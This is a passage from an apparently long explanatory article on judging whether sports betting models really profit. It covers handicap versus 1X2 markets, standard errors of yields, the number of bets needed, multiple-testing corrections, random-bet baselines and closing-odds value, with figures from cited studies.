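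Hegarty and Whelan found that neither the handicap odds nor the season helped to predict refunds, which supports using one refund rate for every match with the same type of line. They didn't test the odds on the total number of goals, which might help because one-goal wins and draws are more common in low-scoring matches.

The resulting forecasts were close to the actual frequencies. On lines ending in .25, they gave the stronger team a 42.3% chance of a full win, and it happened in 42.2% of matches. On lines ending in .75, the figures were 30.4% and 30.3%.

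In a summary of the published version, Hegarty and Whelan say that handicap prices are better guides to the underlying probabilities than 1X2 odds. Their evidence supports the claim that handicap prices are less biased, but it doesn't show that they distinguish better between matches. Showing that would require an accuracy score for both markets on the same event. Lines of −0.5 would allow such a test, because a bet on the favourite at −0.5 wins exactly when a 1X2 bet on that team wins.

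#### Choosing between handicap lines

Constantinou tested only one handicap per match and assumed that results would be similar on other lines, since a model whose forecasts favor betting on a team at one handicap should also favor it at another. But the expected loss can differ between lines even if the model's assessment of the teams doesn't change.

Across 43,235 matches on which Pinnacle offered four lines at once, bets on the level line lost 3.0% and bets on the −0.5 line lost 4.9%. This 1.9-point difference is larger than most of Constantinou's handicap profits at thresholds with more than a thousand bets. In the Premier League, the average loss ranged from 2.5% on whole-goal lines to 3.7% on half-goal lines.

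Hegarty and Whelan suggest that bettors may dislike refunds, or may judge a bet by the margin in its odds without allowing for refunds. They favour the second explanation because the average odds are practically the same on every type of line, which would be a remarkable coincidence if a dislike of refunds were the cause.

### What a result in one market implies for the other

In February 2011, West Brom played Wolves at home. The model gave Wolves a 37% chance of winning and a 64% chance of avoiding defeat. The odds on Wolves were 4.33 to win in the 1X2 market and 2.01 with a half-goal start in the handicap market. The model's probability exceeded the probability implied by the odds by 14 percentage points in both markets, but the expected return was 60% on the 1X2 bet and 29% on the handicap bet. The match ended 1–1, so the 1X2 bet lost and the handicap bet won.

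The higher 1X2 yields in Constantinou's study are therefore not good evidence that 1X2 odds are less accurate. The same advantage in percentage points earns more per unit staked at longer odds, and the results vary more. Constantinou found that handicap stakes had to be up to 5.59 times as large to match the 1X2 profit, and at those stakes the handicap profits were about as volatile.

The profits in the two markets are also not independent evidence that the model works. The 2010/11 listings share 27 matches, and the model backed the same team in both markets every time. Those bets made 12.6 units in the 1X2 market and 6.0 in the handicap market. If Blackpool had lost by two goals at both Stoke and Sunderland, both totals would have been lower.

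An evaluator learns more when a model's results differ between the two markets than when they agree. Knowledge of team strength should help with both kinds of bet, since both depend on the goal difference. If a model makes money on 1X2 bets but does no better than random betting on handicaps, the profit may come from unusually generous 1X2 odds, luck, or skill at forecasting draws. Skill at forecasting draws can't explain Constantinou's 2010/11 profit, because none of the 33 bets was on a draw.

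A model that makes money on handicaps but loses on 1X2 bets may be unable to cover the higher 1X2 margin, especially if it backs outsiders. In the West Brom match, for example, a bettor backing Wolves to avoid defeat could split the stake between the draw at 3.40 and Wolves at 4.33, which would return 1.90 per unit staked if either bet won. The handicap bet on the same outcome paid 2.01.

If a model has only 1X2 results, an evaluator can use matches with a line of −0.5 or +0.5 to estimate how it would do at handicap odds. Each of the model's bets on a team to avoid defeat is settled at both the 1X2 and the handicap odds. Any difference in yield then comes from the odds, because the forecasts and the winning bets are the same. Lines beyond half a goal need a separate test because they also depend on the margin of victory.

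## How many bets it takes to tell profit from luck

Someone who picks bets at random will sometimes finish a season ahead. To judge whether a model's profit could also be luck, an evaluator needs to know how much a yield usually differs from its true value. That difference depends mainly on the odds and the number of bets.

### The standard error of a yield

Suppose a bettor stakes one unit at odds o on a bet with a true yield of r, so that the expected payout is 1 + r. The chance of winning is then (1 + r)/o. A winning bet pays o and a losing one pays nothing, which makes the average squared payout o² × (1 + r)/o, or (1 + r)o. Subtracting the square of the expected payout gives the variance:

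variance = (1 + r)o − (1 + r)²

If a one-unit bet at decimal odds o breaks even on average, the variance of its profit is o − 1. The standard deviation is then 1 unit at odds of 2, about 1.45 at 3.1 and 3 at 10, while a good model might yield an average profit of a few hundredths of a unit per bet.

Over n independent bets, the standard error of the yield is √(variance / n). The observed yield falls within two standard errors of the true yield about 95% of the time. If the odds differ from bet to bet but the true yield doesn't, the evaluator can use the average odds to calculate the variance.

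Dividing the yield by its standard error gives a z-score. By the usual standard, a result is significant if its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when the true yield is zero. For an 80% chance of passing this test, the true yield has to be about 2.8 standard errors above zero, so the number of bets needed is

n = 7.85 × variance / r²

| Odds | True yield 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
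|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 74,500 | 8,300 | 3,000 | 730 |
| 3.1 | 166,000 | 18,600 | 6,800 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 713,000 | 80,600 | 29,500 | 7,700 |

A model that bets on one Premier League match in five would place 76 bets a season and need more than a century to reach 8,300 bets. Betting at the same rate across the 22 leagues that Hegarty and Whelan studied, it would need between five and six seasons.

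#### Refunds, unequal stakes and shared matches

Refunds lower the variance because a refunded bet neither wins nor loses money. If a whole-goal handicap bet at decimal odds o breaks even on average and has a probability v of being refunded, its variance is (1 − v)(o − 1). With refunds in 28.3% of matches, the variance is 28.3% lower than for a bet without refunds at the same odds. Half wins and half losses have a similar effect, since each contributes a quarter as much to the variance as a full win or loss.

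Refunds don't make skill easier to detect, because they lower the yield as well. A bettor who makes 3% on the money that isn't refunded makes only 2.2% on all stakes. That bettor still needs about 8,300 unrefunded bets at odds of 1.95, or 11,500 bets in total.

Unequal stakes reduce the information in a set of bets. If the odds are similar, the effective number of bets is the square of the total stake divided by the sum of the squared stakes. Ninety bets of one unit and ten bets of ten units together provide about as much information as 33 equal bets. Kelly stakes can have this effect when a few bets are much larger than the rest.

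Bets on the same match aren't independent. If a bettor places k bets on each match and the returns on any two of them have a correlation of c, the effective number of independent bets is the total divided by 1 + (k − 1)c. For example, 1,000 bets placed two to a match with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 556 independent bets. Bets on two different results of the same match are negatively correlated because at most one can win, so they make the total profit less variable than independent bets would. In either case, the evaluator can account for the correlation by adding up the profit and stakes for each match, then bootstrapping whole matches.

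Clegg and colleagues' 37,467 in-play bets came from only 280 matches, and the 95% interval for their yield extended about five percentage points either side of the estimate. For the same number of independent flat bets at odds of 2, the interval would have extended one point either side.

### Standard errors for published profits

Here is the formula applied to three of the results from Constantinou.

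| Bets | Threshold | Number | Yield | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X2, average odds | 8 points | 814 | 5.5% | at least 5.4 points | at most 1.0 |
| 1X2, maximum odds | 9 points | 1,049 | 16.9% | at least 5.1 points | at most 3.3 |
| Handicap, maximum odds | 10 points | 1,080 | 2.9% | 2.5 to 3 points | about 1 |

The standard errors for the 1X2 bets are minimums because the summary tables give average odds only for the winning bets. Winners tend to have shorter odds than losers, so these averages are too low, and they also hide the variation among the winners. The 33 bets from 2010/11 are listed individually, and the standard error of their 46% yield is 30 points when calculated from that list, compared with about 25 points from the average odds in the summary. Using the list lowers the z-score from 1.9 to 1.5, so even a 46% yield over 33 bets could be luck.

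Reported profits often come from few bets. Constantinou notes that earlier studies often report profits from a single season, at whichever threshold worked best. In ten of the 13 seasons in the 2020 version of the study, the best 1X2 threshold at average odds selected fewer than 100 bets. With 60 bets at odds of about 3.3, the standard error of the return is roughly 20 percentage points.

Tournaments also have too few matches to tell profit from luck reliably. Domestic leagues can provide more than 30,000 matches, as Garnica-Caparrós and colleagues point out, but the 2026 World Cup had 104. In Ding and colleagues' data, betting on the favourite in every World Cup match made a 10.0% profit, with a standard error of at least 7 percentage points.

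A small yield over many bets can be stronger evidence of skill than a larger yield over few, as three tests by Kaunitz and colleagues show. In the later tests, 265 real-money bets yielded 7.2% and 407 practice bets yielded 5.5%. If the average odds were similar to the 2.30 in the historical simulation, the standard errors were 7.0 and 5.7 points, so neither result would be convincing alone. The historical simulation yielded only 3.5%, but over 56,435 bets the standard error was about 0.5 points and the z-score was above 7.

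### The best of many thresholds

A z-score threshold of 1.96 is meant for a single test. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests on models with a true yield of zero, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a profit above the threshold.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Constantinou reports results at 21 thresholds for 1X2 bets at maximum odds, which raises the required z-score to 3.04. The 16.9% yield passes if its z-score really is 3.3. But the study has four such sets of results, with 94 rows in all, and counting each row as a test raises the required score to 3.46, which the yield doesn't reach.

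The Bonferroni correction is too strict here because the thresholds share many bets, so the 21 thresholds amount to far fewer than 21 independent tests. The z-scores at the neighbouring thresholds are a better reason for doubt. They are at most 1.7 at eight points and 2.2 at ten.

An evaluator can allow for the overlap by simulating the search. A computer draws a result for every match from the market probabilities, tries all the thresholds on those results and records the highest z-score. After several thousand repetitions, the share of runs whose highest z-score is at least 3.3 is the chance of finding such a result by luck. The simulation has to cover every version of the model that the evaluator tried, including those left out of the published paper.

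Choosing the threshold on earlier seasons avoids the problem but leaves fewer bets for the test.

### Testing a model against random bets

Researchers can also measure how much profit luck alone produces by simulating random bets. Wunderlich describes doing this with Memmert on a set of real women's tennis matches. They repeatedly chose a given number of outcomes at random, settled the bets at the published odds, and counted how often the yield exceeded a given level. More than 5% of the random strategies yielded at least 10% over 100 bets, and more than 5% yielded at least 15% over 50 bets. Neither yield would therefore be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

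The formula gives a similar answer. At odds of 2, the standard error over 100 bets is 10 points. If random bets lose 5% on average, a 10% profit is 1.5 standard errors above that, and luck would produce a profit at least that large about 7% of the time.

Wunderlich and Memmert also looked at data from football and American football, and found that a lucky profit is more likely when the bookmaker's margin is low or the odds are long. They recommend reporting any betting profit together with the chance that random bets would have done as well.

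For a fair test, the random bets need similar odds to the model's:

1. Sort all the outcomes on offer into narrow bands of odds, using the same type of price as the model's simulation (average, maximum or one bookmaker's).
2. For each of the model's bets, draw a random outcome from the same band and season. For handicap bets, match the type of line as well.
3. Settle the random bets with the model's stakes and calculate the yield.
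4. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the share of runs that did at least as well as the model.

If the model could place only one bet per match, the random bettor must follow the same rule. The random bets should also have similar odds to the model's. Kaunitz and colleagues' random bets had average odds of 3.10, compared with 2.30 for their strategy. A break-even bet has a standard deviation of 1.45 at odds of 3.10 and 1.14 at odds of 2.30, so the random yields would be spread too widely.

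This procedure tests whether a model beats random picks, which is easier than making a profit. Constantinou's 814 bets had a yield about one standard error above zero. Random bets at such odds lose roughly 9%, and the yield was nearly three standard errors above that loss. Without adjusting for the choice of threshold, the result is fairly good evidence that the model's picks were better than random, but almost no evidence that they were profitable.

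Random betting at very long odds can produce large profits even over thousands of bets. Browne, Rockloff and colleagues (2015), in *Delusions of Expertise*, simulated equal bets on randomly chosen horses in 211 Australian races. They concluded that a gambler would need more than 10,000 bets and a net return above 9% to count as an expert. The formula gives a 9% threshold over 10,000 bets when the average odds are between about 20 and 30. Such an average is plausible for randomly chosen horses, because a few extreme outsiders raise it a lot.

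### The case for a z-score above 3

Researchers have tried hundreds of betting strategies, though a single study may report only a few tests. *Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) reviewed 628 tests from 46 papers on point-spread betting, the American equivalent of handicap betting. At the usual odds of about 1.91 on either side, point-spread bettors must win 52.4% of their bets to break even.

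None of the papers corrected for the number of strategies tested. Many tests were also nearly identical, such as betting on home underdogs in the same NBA seasons at a spread of 8.5 points and again at 9. Unprofitable strategies are less likely to be published, so the literature makes success look more common than it is.

A Bonferroni correction for 628 tests requires a z-score of 3.95, or 4.11 if another 628 tests went unpublished. To reduce overlap among the tests, Vandenbruaene and colleagues cut the list to 85 and applied three different corrections, all of which required a z-score of at least 3. Even with 20 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is just above 3. The researchers therefore recommend a z-score of 3 as the general standard for betting research, as others have done for finance.

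None of the strategies was significantly profitable by that standard, though some won significantly more than half of their bets. In six of the 45 tests of backing home underdogs, for example, the win rate differed from 50% with a z-score beyond 3. The errors in the odds seem to have been real but too small to cover the margin. Vandenbruaene and colleagues also found that strategies tested on more bets made lower profits, as one would expect if many of the high profits were luck.

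Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 50 strategies that researchers try has a true yield of 3% and the rest break even. Suppose also that each test has enough bets to give a good strategy an 80% chance of reaching a z-score of 1.96. Only about 40% of the profitable results that reach 1.96 will then come from good strategies. If the researchers require the stricter z-score of 3 instead, the share rises to about 86%.

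Requiring a higher z-score also makes more of the good strategies fail. In the example, their chance of passing drops from 80% to 42%. Restoring it to 80% would take nearly twice as many bets, or about 15,500 at odds of 1.95. That is a lot to require of someone who chose one model and one threshold in advance and tested them once on new matches, so 1.96 is reasonable in that case. A high z-score can't make up for a look-ahead error or for odds that nobody could have got.

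### A small profit over 68,339 bets

By these standards, a yield of 1.3% can be better evidence than one of 17%. Brown and Reade (*The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds*, 2018) studied tipsters on OddsPortal, an odds-comparison website that ranks users by the returns on their tips but gives no prizes. They collected all the tips that 4,995 randomly chosen users made from 2012 to early 2017, covering 22 sports. To keep the bets independent, they used only the first outcome listed for each event, such as a home win.

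The strategy was to back an outcome if more than half of the tipsters had chosen it and the event had at least two tips. It made 1.317% over 68,339 bets at average odds. The standard deviation of the return per bet was 99.45%, which gives a standard error of 0.38 percentage points and a z-score of about 3.5. The average loss across all 310,127 available bets was 2.3%.

| Bets backed by a majority of | Number | Yield | z-score |
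|---|---|---|---|
| All tipsters, any number of tips | 142,875 | 0.006% | 0.0 |
| All tipsters, at least two tips | 68,339 | 1.317% | 3.5 |
| Experienced tipsters, at least two tips | 74,013 | 0.824% | 2.2 |
| Tipsters with better past returns, at least two tips | 74,028 | 1.117% | 2.9 |

The 1.317% is the best of four results, but a z-score of 3.5 is still clearly significant after correcting for four tests. Following only the experienced or previously successful tipsters didn't help. But the differences between the crowds are small, and Brown and Reade found no significant difference in how much information the crowds' tips contained.

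A larger number of bets doesn't show whether a bettor could have got the recorded odds. OddsPortal records the average odds at the time of each tip, but a bettor can't know which outcome has a majority until most of the tips are in. By then, the odds recorded with the early tips may no longer be available. On the other hand, a bettor who can shop around could get better odds than the average. The profit was only 1.3%, so slightly better or worse odds could decide whether the strategy was worth following.

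### Whether profitable patterns last

Even a profit that isn't due to luck may not continue. Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher (2020), in *Short and long-term biases in European football pre-game betting markets*, tested six simple strategies at average odds in each of Europe's five biggest leagues from 2005/06 to 2018/19. The strategies included backing every home team, backing or opposing newly promoted teams, and backing teams with much larger crowds than their opponents.

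Six of the 30 combinations of league and strategy made a profit over the 14 seasons. The highest yield, 6.3%, came from backing promoted teams away from home in Germany. The same strategy lost 16.7% in France, 20.4% in Italy and 21.7% in England. The German yield was 50% in 2015/16 and −51% three seasons later.

The league's fixtures allowed 526 bets with this German strategy. At average odds of 4, the standard error would be nearly 8 points, and away wins by promoted teams probably had longer odds. The strategy's result, the best of 30, was therefore less than one standard error above zero. In England, betting against promoted teams in their away games looks steadier, with a profit in ten of the 14 seasons and 4.4% overall. But at odds of about 1.8, its z-score over 714 bets would be only 1.3.

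Profitable seasons are common even for losing strategies. If a bettor backs all 380 home teams in a season at odds of 2.5 and the true yield is −5%, the standard error of the season's yield is about 6 percentage points, and the bettor will make a profit in roughly one season in five. Winkelmann and colleagues found that most of the biases they measured came from a few seasons. In England, for example, the apparent advantage of backing home teams came from seasons before 2011.

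*Betting Market Inefficiencies in European Football* (2020) analysed 14 seasons of the same five leagues and compared the results with simulated efficient markets. The number of apparently inefficient periods was barely higher than luck would produce. Small samples can also make an inefficient market look efficient, as Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues (2024) showed with simulations in *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?*

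American evidence is similar. Vandenbruaene and colleagues report that backing home underdogs in the NFL was profitable between 1973 and 1987, but the result was statistically significant only by the ordinary test, not the stricter one. In later periods these bets won less than half the time. Another study found profits from backing home teams in play-off games, but researchers who checked more games found none.

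A profit that fades may have been luck, or bookmakers may have corrected a real mistake. Margins in the five football leagues fell from over 10% to about 5% during the same period, so bookmakers were clearly changing their pricing. For someone deciding whether to bet now, the explanation matters less than recent results on matches outside the data used to find the pattern.

### What 1,139 baseball games reveal

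The bookmaker's profit is noisy too, so studying it instead of the bettor's doesn't avoid the problem. In *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, Dmochowski (2026) asked whether bookmakers earn extra money by setting worse prices on the teams the public likes. The data covered 1,139 Major League Baseball games between the end of May and late August 2026, and included the share of money that customers of the bookmaker DraftKings bet on each side. The bets gave the favourite a handicap of 1.5 runs, so none could end in a refund.

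A bookmaker with perfectly balanced bets would have kept 4.39% of the money staked. Dmochowski estimated that the bookmaker in the study kept 5.20%, with a 95% interval from 0.88% to 9.35%. The interval is wide because the profit on a single game had a standard deviation of 73.8% of the money staked. Narrowing it to one percentage point either side of the estimate would take about 21,000 games.

The study also found that, compared with the results, the market probabilities overstated the home side's chance by 0.48 percentage points on average, with an interval from −2.42 to +3.38. At even prices and this bookmaker's margin, a bettor needs the prices to be off by about 2.3 points to break even. Nearly three months of baseball games were therefore too few to rule out a profit from betting against every home team, or even from backing every one.

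Errors in part of the price range are even harder to detect. Dmochowski's largest gap between the prices and the results was 5.8 points, which would imply a yield of nearly 7% on even-money bets if it were real. In simulations, a bookmaker with perfect prices could produce a gap as large as 9.4 points by chance, so the study's failure to find mispricing is weak evidence that the prices were accurate.

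In simulations, the bookmaker's profit was a good test only for errors that overpriced the sides the public backed. It revealed a five-point error of this kind 88% of the time. When the errors were unrelated to the public's preferences, it revealed them 6% of the time, about as often as it gave a false alarm.

A high z-score can rule out luck as the explanation for a difference without showing what caused it. In Dmochowski's study, the public placed 56.4% of its money on the home side in games where that side lost the bet, and 50.6% in games where it won. The p-value was 0.0004, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.5. But when Dmochowski separated games with a home favourite from those with an away favourite, the difference disappeared in both groups. The public liked favourites, and home favourites had happened to do slightly worse than their prices implied.

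### Less noisy measures

#### Scores over all matches

Much of the difficulty in detecting a profit comes from the margin, which reduces the average yield without making the results less variable. Suppose both sides of a handicap bet have a market probability of 50% and odds of 1.92. In every match one side's true chance is 53%, and the model correctly identifies that side and its chance. These are the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of a z-score above 1.96:

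| Test | Matches needed |
|---|---|
| Yield at the real odds (true value 1.8%) | 23,300 |
| Model's Brier score against the market's, paired by match | 8,700 |
| Yield at margin-free odds (true value 6%) | 2,200 |

The paired comparison needs fewer matches than the real yield because the margin doesn't affect it. It needs more matches than the margin-free yield does because it tests whether the model is more accurate than the market, which is harder than picking the right side. In this example, testing whether the model should get any weight in a pool with the market probabilities is about as sensitive as the margin-free yield. When the disagreements vary in size, the pool also has the advantage of giving larger ones more influence.

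In a regression on all 310,127 bets in Brown and Reade's data, an outcome backed by a majority of tipsters was 1.6 percentage points more likely to win than its odds suggested, with a z-score of 9.6. But betting on all of those outcomes made a profit of only 0.006%, with a z-score of zero. The tips clearly contained information that the odds lacked, but it was worth almost exactly enough to cover the margin.

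#### The price taken against the closing odds

Many bets at early odds can be judged before the match is played. The evaluator multiplies the odds taken by the closing market probability and subtracts one:

closing value = odds taken × closing market probability − 1

If a bettor takes odds of 2.10 on a team and both sides of the bet close at 1.95, the closing market probability is 50% and the closing value is 5%. Dividing 2.10 by 1.95 would give a value of 7.7%, which is too high because the closing odds still contain the bookmaker's margin.

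If the closing probability is right, a bet's closing value is its expected yield, and the result of the match adds only noise. The closing value varies much less than the profit because odds usually move by a few per cent, while a bet at evens gains or loses the whole stake. If the closing value averages 1% with a standard deviation of 6% from bet to bet, about 280 bets are enough to detect that average, compared with some 75,000 to detect a yield of 1% from profits at odds of 1.95.

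The measure assumes that closing probabilities are correct on average for the bets the model selects, not just over all matches. The bets Kaunitz and colleagues selected won 1.5 percentage points less often than the average closing odds implied, so a yield estimated from those odds would have been about twice the actual yield.

The favourite-longshot bias causes a similar error. Suppose proportional removal of the margin gives an outsider a 14% chance of winning, but its true chance is 12%. A bet at 7.50 then has a closing value of 5% and a true expected yield of −10%. If a model backs outsiders, the evaluator should remove the margin with a method that corrects for the bias.

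Closing odds can also move for reasons unrelated to a team's chances. In a small market, stakes from the bettor or from people following the same tips may shorten the price. The closing value would then be positive even if the original bet was poor. Bookmakers may also move prices to balance their books. Dmochowski found no sign of this at DraftKings, where changes in the public's share of the money had no detectable effect on the price over the next 12 hours. But those figures combine all customers, so they can't show how the bookmaker responded to its best-informed ones.

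The comparison can also miss skill. If a model has information that never reaches the market, its bets will make money without the odds moving in their favour. A model that bets at a single bookmaker's closing odds will have a closing value of about minus the margin when judged against those same odds, however good its forecasts are.

An evaluator can check the assumption by comparing the number of winning bets with the number expected from the closing probabilities. Over 1,000 bets at close to even odds, the win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so this check would usually miss an error as large as the one in Kaunitz and colleagues' data. A good average closing value over a few hundred bets is therefore strong evidence that a model predicts price movements, but it is evidence of profit only to the extent that larger samples support the accuracy of the closing odds for that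 kind of bet.
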